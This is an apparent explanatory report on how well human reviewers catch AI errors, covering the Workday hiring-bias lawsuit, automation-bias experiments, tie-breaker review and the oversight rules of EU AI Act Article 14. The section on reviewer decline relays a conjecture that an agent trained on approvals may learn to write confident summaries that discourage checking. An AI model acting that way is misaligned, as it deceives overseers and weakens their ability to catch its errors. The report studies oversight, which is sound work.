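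The court dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case continue under the theory of disparate impact, which holds that a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it harms a protected group more than others. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains how a vendor can be a defendant. The court found that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing indicated that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent if they had delegated to it their usual task of rejecting and advancing applicants.

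The age claim's reliance on disparate impact is still open to challenge. Workday argues that the federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no such claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have agreed. The judge in Mobley's case ruled the other way. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's running list of rulings in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had also allowed claims under California law to proceed in June. Federal agencies may support disparate-impact claims less than before, since a 2025 executive order put this type of liability under scrutiny.

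The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data that a bias test needs. In May 2026, the court ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its own bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the court also held that Workday did not have to produce applicant data that belongs to its customers. A vendor can therefore keep its bias-test results from people who say its tools harmed them, provided its lawyers direct the testing in this way.

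On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of classes of applicants, alleging discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10. It also asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which the court had provisionally approved in 2025 and which more than 15,000 people have joined. If the court breaks up the group, those people would have to pursue their claims individually.

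Workday disputes that its AI scored most of these people. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. An age-based impact ratio cannot be calculated without ages.

Workday also compared the plaintiffs' accounts of applying to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Testing whether the features affected one group more than another would require comparing selection rates by group with the features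 on and off.

As of early December 2026, the court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. It will hear both sides' arguments about the group claims on March 9, 2027.

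## How well do people catch AI errors?

Many organisations rely on human review, in which a person examines an AI decision and can change it, to catch errors that automated checks miss. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Researchers have tested this by showing people real or simulated AI output and recording what they did with it.

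### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. The opposite mistake, giving good advice too little weight, is called automation neglect. A reviewer can therefore do harm by accepting a wrong answer or by changing a right one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure these mistakes with two rates:

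undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

Someone who approves everything has an undercorrection rate of 100% and an overcorrection rate of zero.

When errors are rare, a reviewer who approves everything can look both faster and more accurate than a careful one, unless someone traces the missed errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones. The reviewer flags 8 errors and about 50 right answers, so about six in seven flags are mistaken. Overall, the careful reviewer handles about 949 answers correctly, compared with 990 for a colleague who approves everything.

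A system's good track record can also make people less watchful. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias grew after a system had performed well.

### Checking figures from company reports

In a study published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. They recruited the participants through an online platform for paid tasks. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (a scope is a category of emissions), and marked each claim as correct or incorrect. No AI was involved, because the researchers wrote the claims themselves to control the errors.

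The first three claims were either all correct or all incorrect, to give participants a good or bad first impression of the AI. Only the other seven counted towards the results, and four were incorrect. Participants judged about two thirds of the seven correctly. Someone who accepted every claim would have scored 43%, and someone who rejected every claim would have scored 57%.

How many errors people caught depended heavily on the type of error:

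| What was wrong with the figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| It contained a mistake such as two confused digits | 82% |
| It came from the wrong year or scope in the table | About 77% |
| It broke a rule about which figures count | 31% |

Participants often failed to apply the rules, even though they were at the bottom of every screen. Lack of expertise also led them to reject correct figures. Only 21% correctly judged a figure from BlackBerry's report, a task that required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased energy.

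Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a claim. This group rejected fewer claims, so it missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Its accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and working time. The typing requirement did not make reviewers less accurate overall, but it would be a poor choice where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary rejection.

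A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The sum was small and most people could not win it, so a larger reward might work better. The first three claims also had no meaningful effect, but three answers give people much less experience of a system than months of using it at work.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Sceptics were more accurate than people who liked AI, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven claims were wrong, so a general tendency to reject was more likely to improve accuracy than it would be with a system that is nearly always right.

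The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't separate the errors people missed because they trusted the AI from those they would have made anyway on difficult tables.

### Teachers and wrong grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the AI label by attaching it to only some copies of an error. They randomly divided 1,339 teachers in Greece into four groups. Each teacher reviewed one student exercise in their own subject, along with a list showing which of its five answers were correct and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10.

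In two groups, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the suggested grade was too harsh. In the other two, the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. For each kind of error, one group read that a colleague had given the grade and the other that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. Goulas and colleagues measured the remaining error as

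fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have a gap of 3.

For harsh grades, the average gap was about 1.39 points with the human label and 1.59 with the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. The published increase of 22% comes from a regression model, in which the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.302 points. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference.

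The label explains only a small part of the remaining error. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had given the harsh grade, the average gap was nearly half of the original three points. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested grade, moving their own grade towards it whoever had supposedly given it.

It is less clear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of its effect to teachers seeing a strict AI system as capable and responsible. But teachers rated the AI less favourably than a human colleague, even when the grading was harsh, so that explanation is hard to accept without further evidence. Megalokonomou says in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The label's effect was strongest among younger, more educated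 and more technically confident teachers.

Checking a grade resembles some business reviews, such as checking an applicant's score or the severity rating of a software flaw. In both cases, the reviewer has relevant expertise, sees a number alongside the evidence, and can change it. But each teacher checked only one exercise and had a list of correct answers, which made the fair grade easy to work out. Business reviewers often handle a long queue of mostly correct decisions and have to find the evidence themselves, which could lead them to miss more errors. The teachers also had less at stake, since their grades didn't affect real students.

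The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI label can change how experts treat the same error, but it does not justify applying the 22% figure to other work. The distinction between harsh and lenient errors is also hard to apply elsewhere. A harsh grade is fairly similar to a low score for a job applicant, but in alert triage it is unclear whether analysts would see escalating an alert or closing it as the strict decision. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she expects similar problems in hiring and healthcare, but advised caution about applying the results to other countries and professions.

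### Choosing between equally good applicants

A hiring reviewer may have to choose among several suitable people, so no single choice is clearly wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examines how biased AI recommendations affect such choices. The study, led from the University of Washington, had 528 online participants in the United States and covered 16 occupations.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. Other people had rated the work histories of these four as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified. Wilson and colleagues discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds because participants chose him, and another 429 because of a mistake in the simulated recommendations, which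 left 1,526.

Each participant had to choose three of four qualified candidates, which meant two people from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often the majority was white. Participants first chose without AI and then saw recommendations from a simulated system. The moderately biased versions copied or reversed racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models. The severely biased versions recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the results for the eight better-paid occupations.

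| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no preference on their own but followed the AI's preference closely, whichever group it favoured. They measurably resisted the AI only when its bias was severe, and even then they followed it about 90% of the time. In the eight lower-paid occupations, the figure was about 85%.

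The AI influenced even participants who called its recommendations poor. When it recommended only non-white candidates for a better-paid job, the probability that these participants chose mostly white candidates fell by 45 percentage points.

Participants who followed the AI did not choose weaker candidates, because the four résumés were equally good. Letting a recommendation break a tie is reasonable in a single case, so the discrimination appears only across many shortlists. The experiment does not show whether people would follow an AI that favoured clearly weaker candidates, because the simulated system never recommended the unqualified one.

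In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. According to the European Commission, whose research centre ran the study, the 1,411 professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that they largely ignored the advice, so the discriminatory recommendations influenced them less than those in the American experiment influenced its participants.

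Professional experience may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in country, task and design. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants with more hiring experience were not detectably better at resisting the AI.

### Radiologists with a good adviser

Reviewers make a mistake when they ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well 227 professional radiologists used such advice. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

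Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it saw only the X-ray. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

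The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but they did affect the radiologists' estimates. With AI help, the radiologists gave estimates 18% closer to the AI's and took about 4% longer than without it. As in the emissions experiment, paying for accuracy made no significant difference, although the bonus here was $120.

Agarwal and colleagues use a formula to describe how a radiologist combines the two sources:

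log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. The weights b and d show how strongly the radiologist relies on each source, and both should be 1. Automation bias means b is larger than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, which is clear automation neglect.

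Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI evidence favours disease by nine to one. Giving that evidence full weight would raise the estimate to 90%, but giving it a weight of 0.26 raises it only to 64%.

Neglect alone does not explain why the average failed to improve, because giving good evidence too little weight should still help a little. The AI and the radiologist examine the same X-ray, so the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already taken into account. The formula gives the correct answer only if the AI evidence leaves out this overlap. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists behaved as if there were no overlap and so counted some of the evidence twice.

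This reduced accuracy most when the AI was unsure. When it put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates, although a correct calculation would on average have lowered them. Their accuracy fell in these cases but rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Results also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with AI help.

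The AI model was an academic one that gave only probabilities. Radiologists might use a newer system differently, especially one that explains its findings.

### When people defer too much or too little

The teachers stayed too close to wrong grades, and the radiologists made too little use of good predictions. Both results are consistent with people moving part of the way towards any suggestion they see, without adjusting enough for its quality. A reviewer who does this will keep some of the error in a bad suggestion and lose some of the benefit of a good one. The same person can therefore defer too much in one case and too little in the next. The radiologists, for example, underused the AI's predictions overall but were still misled by uncertain ones.

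People seem most likely to defer too much to AI when they have little basis for their own judgement. Wilson and colleagues' participants, who had a few minutes to choose between equally good candidates, reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. In the emissions task, people caught most misread digits but accepted most figures that broke a rule they did not fully understand. Expertise does not fully prevent this, because the teachers deferred too much even though they knew their subject and could see which answers were correct.

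Ignoring the AI's advice matters most when the AI is more accurate than the person and provides information the person lacks. An organisation can't tell whether a reviewer is too trusting or too sceptical just from how often they overrule the system, because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong.

Encouraging reviewers to be sceptical is therefore not a reliable remedy. Sceptics did better at checking emissions figures, but teachers who rated the AI poorly still deferred to its harsh grades. Scepticism can also do harm when errors are rare, because reviewers may reject more correct answers. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, rejecting 1% more of the correct ones adds about ten unnecessary rejections, as many as there were errors.

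These experiments provide little evidence about how well people stay alert during long periods of nearly perfect output. More than half of the scored emissions figures were wrong, and so was every suggested grade. Researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them, but reviewers who encounter an error every few minutes may stay more alert than those who encounter one a week.

### What people can add

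People are most useful when they have information that the system lacks. In the radiology experiment, clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, while the AI predictions did not significantly improve them. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy area on an X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes an infection more likely, while cancer is more likely if the patient has no cough. The AI model could not use this information because it was trained only on images.

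The improvement was modest, and it came from information that an AI system could also use if it had access. Agarwal and colleagues note that privacy rules and practical difficulties make clinical histories hard to obtain for training. Human reviewers may lose this advantage if organisations give AI systems the relevant records, but some local knowledge is never written down. Dolan reports that teachers in the grading experiment mentioned students' learning difficulties and family problems. The maintainers of Temporal Server likewise lowered a severity rating because they knew what an attacker would need in practice.

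People familiar with the work can also notice that a result is implausible without having a rule that explains why, so they can question results that nobody thought to write a check for. Ahuja found the wrong answer key in his own test this way, after several automated checks had passed it.

People's ability to catch AI errors depends on their knowledge of the subject. Most participants in the emissions experiment did not notice when a figure broke the counting rules, even though they had the rules in front of them. Reviewers without the relevant background may catch typing errors but miss the mistakes that most need human judgement. Experts who have only the information the AI was given can offer a second opinion on it, but they cannot supply the missing context.

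## Which forms of human review catch more errors?

Most of the reviewers described so far, including the teachers and the radiologists, saw the AI's answer before reaching their own, and they often gave it too much or too little weight. An organisation can avoid this by having a person judge each case without seeing the AI's answer, but it then needs a way to settle disagreements between the two.

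### Judging separately, with a tie-breaker

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure of this kind:

1. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets with 41,809 yes-or-no judgements by 1,229 people. In four of the datasets, doctors examined skin lesions or growths in the colon. In the others, people tried to identify fake videos, false headlines or fake hotel reviews, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. To simulate the procedure, the researchers took every possible pair of people who had judged a case unaided and combined their answers with the AI's. They compared the results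 with those of people who had received the AI's answer as advice.

The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points.

The tie-breaker procedure usually remained more accurate than AI advice even when the advice came with an explanation. Four datasets included people who saw explained advice, in 16 set-ups. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so the second person was little better than guessing.

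### The accuracy formula

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the procedure's accuracy. It assumes that all the judgements are independent and that both people are equally accurate:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is the probability that a person is right and a is the probability that the AI is right. In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. In the third term, the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI.

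Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.826

The procedure is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the people or the AI alone. The second person has to judge the 38% of cases in which the first person and the AI disagree (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8).

A similar formula describes a person who receives advice:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × a × r

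When the person and the AI disagree, the person accepts a share r of the AI's right advice and a share w of its wrong advice. In the ten datasets, r averaged 34% and w averaged 20%. With these values, the person in the example is right 75.4% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

The 82.6% estimate is too high because the same cases tend to be difficult for both people and AI systems. In the example, the second person is expected to reject a wrong AI answer 70% of the time, but the average in the datasets was 47%. Putting the measured rates into the last two terms lowers the result to 79.6%, about the same as the AI alone. These averages come from very different tasks, so 79.6% is only a rough estimate.

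People can also lower the accuracy of a highly accurate AI system. If people are right 90% of the time and the AI 99% of the time, the first formula gives an accuracy of 98.8%. An organisation should therefore compare the procedure both with the AI working alone and with AI advice.

### What the tie-breaker gains and loses

The two methods differ in how they resolve disagreements:

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Resolved correctly with AI advice | Resolved correctly by a second person |
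|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice usually kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This helped when the AI was wrong, but in disagreements the AI was more often right than wrong. Based on these averages, a second person would preserve about 78 more of the AI's right answers per 1,000 cases and let through about 43 more of its wrong ones.

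The extra accuracy takes more human work than having one person do the whole job without AI. The first person still judges every case from scratch, and a second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, or about 33% on average. For 1,000 cases, that means about 330 extra judgements to get about 45 more right answers, or roughly seven judgements for each.

Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally. By the averages above, the extra wrong acceptances outweigh the gain if wrongly accepting an AI answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. Suppose an AI system classifies a real intrusion as harmless and the first analyst disagrees. At the average rates, a second analyst would side with the AI 53% of the time, and the organisation would dismiss the intrusion. An analyst who received the AI's answer as advice would switch to it only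 20% of the time.

The procedure can also catch intrusions that the AI flags and the first analyst overlooks. In all ten datasets, it found a larger share of the cases people were looking for, such as cancers or fake videos, than AI advice did. Whether it would miss fewer intrusions therefore depends on how often the AI misses them, which an organisation would have to measure on its own alerts.

Accuracy also depends on who the second person is. In five datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without AI advice, so Berger and colleagues could divide them into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When one of the most accurate people acted as tie-breaker, accuracy was 17 percentage points higher than with AI advice for the weakest group and 5.6 points higher for the strongest. When the tie-breaker was one of the least accurate people, every group did slightly worse than with AI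 advice. An organisation can therefore reserve its most experienced reviewers for disputed cases.

No one in these datasets worked as a tie-breaker. The second person judged the case without knowing it was in dispute, and a real tie-breaker might take more care.

### Checking an agent that takes many steps

A second doctor can quickly examine the same image, but repeating an AI agent's work on dozens of web pages or files could take more time than the agent saves. Reviewers therefore usually work from a record of what the agent did.

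In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer.

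The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. But the flowchart may have done worse because it draws attention to the agent's process, and participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable.

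For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the list. The display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
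|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts calculated from the published percentages and averages show that participants recognised no more errors with the new display. Accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the original display. They recognised errors faster with the new display, but the study was so small that chance could explain this.

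The rise in confidence is more worrying, because it was largest when participants accepted a wrong answer. The display repeated the agent's own account of its work, so it gave a green tick to requirements that the agent wrongly reported as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

### Comparing the output with the work behind it

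People found more errors when they could review a finished task as a diagram. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that makes this diagram from the task's record. Each box is a step, which the reviewer can open to see its input and output, or run again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks in 46 sessions. They had the diagram in half of the sessions, and in the other half they had only the instructions, a checklist of the agent's progress and the output.

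Every task contained an error. Some were the agent's mistakes, and others came from faulty instructions.

| Error | Recognised without the diagram | Recognised with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional location on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The instructions sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions left out a list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
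| The agent saved old customer reviews along with new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. The missing book list, for example, appeared as a missing branch. The diagram helped less with the CV, because the agent had carried out the right step but reached the wrong conclusion. An employer using a similar diagram to check a résumé screener could confirm that the system had read every résumé, but would still have to read some of them to judge its decisions.

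Wu and colleagues also recorded how participants checked the work. When participants looked only at the output, they recognised the error in 1 of 10 sessions. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the agent had succeeded. When participants looked at both the output and the diagram without comparing them, they recognised the error in 4 of 8 sessions. When they cross-checked sources, for instance by comparing the instructions with the output or rerunning a step, they recognised it in 17 of 23. Cross-checking worked in 6 of 10 sessions even without the diagram.

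Participants chose their own methods, so those who cross-checked may have been more careful in other ways. Every task also contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results support cross-checking as a way to find errors, but they do not show how much correct work it would lead people to reject.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Neither of these studies followed reviewers over weeks or months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people become worse at overseeing AI the longer they do it.

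They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and results faster than a person can follow, and that people who are repeatedly asked for approval start to give it without paying close attention. People also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills to recognise a mistake and are poorly prepared to step in when a rare and serious failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

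Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever is easy to read, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on research into older kinds of automation, software developers' accounts of their work, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI. That study did not measure whether people became worse at catching errors. The training effect that Mitchell and colleagues describe is a possibility that they do not demonstrate.

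The best reply is that reviewers miss errors because their tools are poor. The study by Wu and colleagues supports this, since participants recognised the error about twice as often when they had the diagram. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no display can prevent fatigue in a long session. The green ticks in the other study are consistent with their first point. Even with the diagram, participants missed the error in 8 of 23 sessions, although the researchers had asked them to judge whether the task had succeeded. Better tools seem worth having, but the existing studies cannot show whether they prevent reviewers' performance from declining over time.

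Another reply is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a person using a search engine only has to evaluate results, whereas a person using an agent has to decide whether to let it act and keep track of a changing plan.

Berger and colleagues suggest that judging cases independently, as in the tie-breaker procedure, would at least keep reviewers in practice, but they could not test this with their data.

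### Planted errors, rotation and review by risk

Among many other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses too many could take a break, change tasks or receive training. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports similar advice from consultant Leigh Coney, who also suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team.

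Organisations usually have no estimate of how many errors their reviewers miss, and planting errors would give them one. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check a system every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out".

The estimate depends on which kinds of errors are planted. In the emissions experiment, people caught most misread digits but missed most figures that broke a counting rule. An organisation that planted only wrong digits would therefore greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Organisations also need to plant many errors, because a reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. They must then remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

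Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks, or between work with and without AI. Coney recommends rotating reviews among teams, appointing a different "AI skeptic" each week and occasionally bringing in outside experts, who are less used to the system. Rotation could reduce boredom and overfamiliarity, but a new reviewer may lack the background to notice a subtle mistake.

American Banker reports no trial of these measures, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test the ones they propose. Planted errors and rotation are plausible ways to improve review, but neither source shows how many more errors they would catch in AI output.

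Review by risk means reserving people's attention for the decisions that could do the most harm. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying which actions an agent may take alone and requiring explicit approval for the others. This approach has some experimental support. Canale's simulated security system kept most of its detected attacks by sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, but the test measured only which alerts reached a person, not how well the person judged them.

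Requiring reviewers to type the correct value, another way to slow them down, made no clear difference to accuracy in the emissions experiment. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviewers whose checks get shorter while their approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to evaluate employees. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also wait longer before clicking.

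Any of these measures can make review take more time than the AI saves. Hall gives a hypothetical example in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education and credit assessment.

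The requirement is in Article 14 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

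- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

The second item refers to automation bias by name. Article 14 does not specify how many errors a reviewer must catch or whether the reviewer should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer.

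The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Unlike the tie-breaker procedure, this rule does not let one reviewer and the AI outvote the other reviewer, so it protects better against false matches. However, one mistaken reviewer can block a correct match.

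Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly makes only providers responsible for making people aware of automation bias. Providers control the design and instructions, but deployers control other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to raise awareness. They also warn that providers may merely add a notice, and that focusing on this one bias may encourage people to reject too many correct answers.

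Enforcement will be difficult because a single wrong decision cannot prove automation bias. The reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions reviewers received or look for decisions made suspiciously fast.

Sometimes the right answer is disputed. In one example, a provider promises that its hiring software will meet the four-fifths rule. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the promised 0.8. The reviewer may still consider the result fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold.

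Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but only an experiment could measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

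These duties do not apply yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives as reasons delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.
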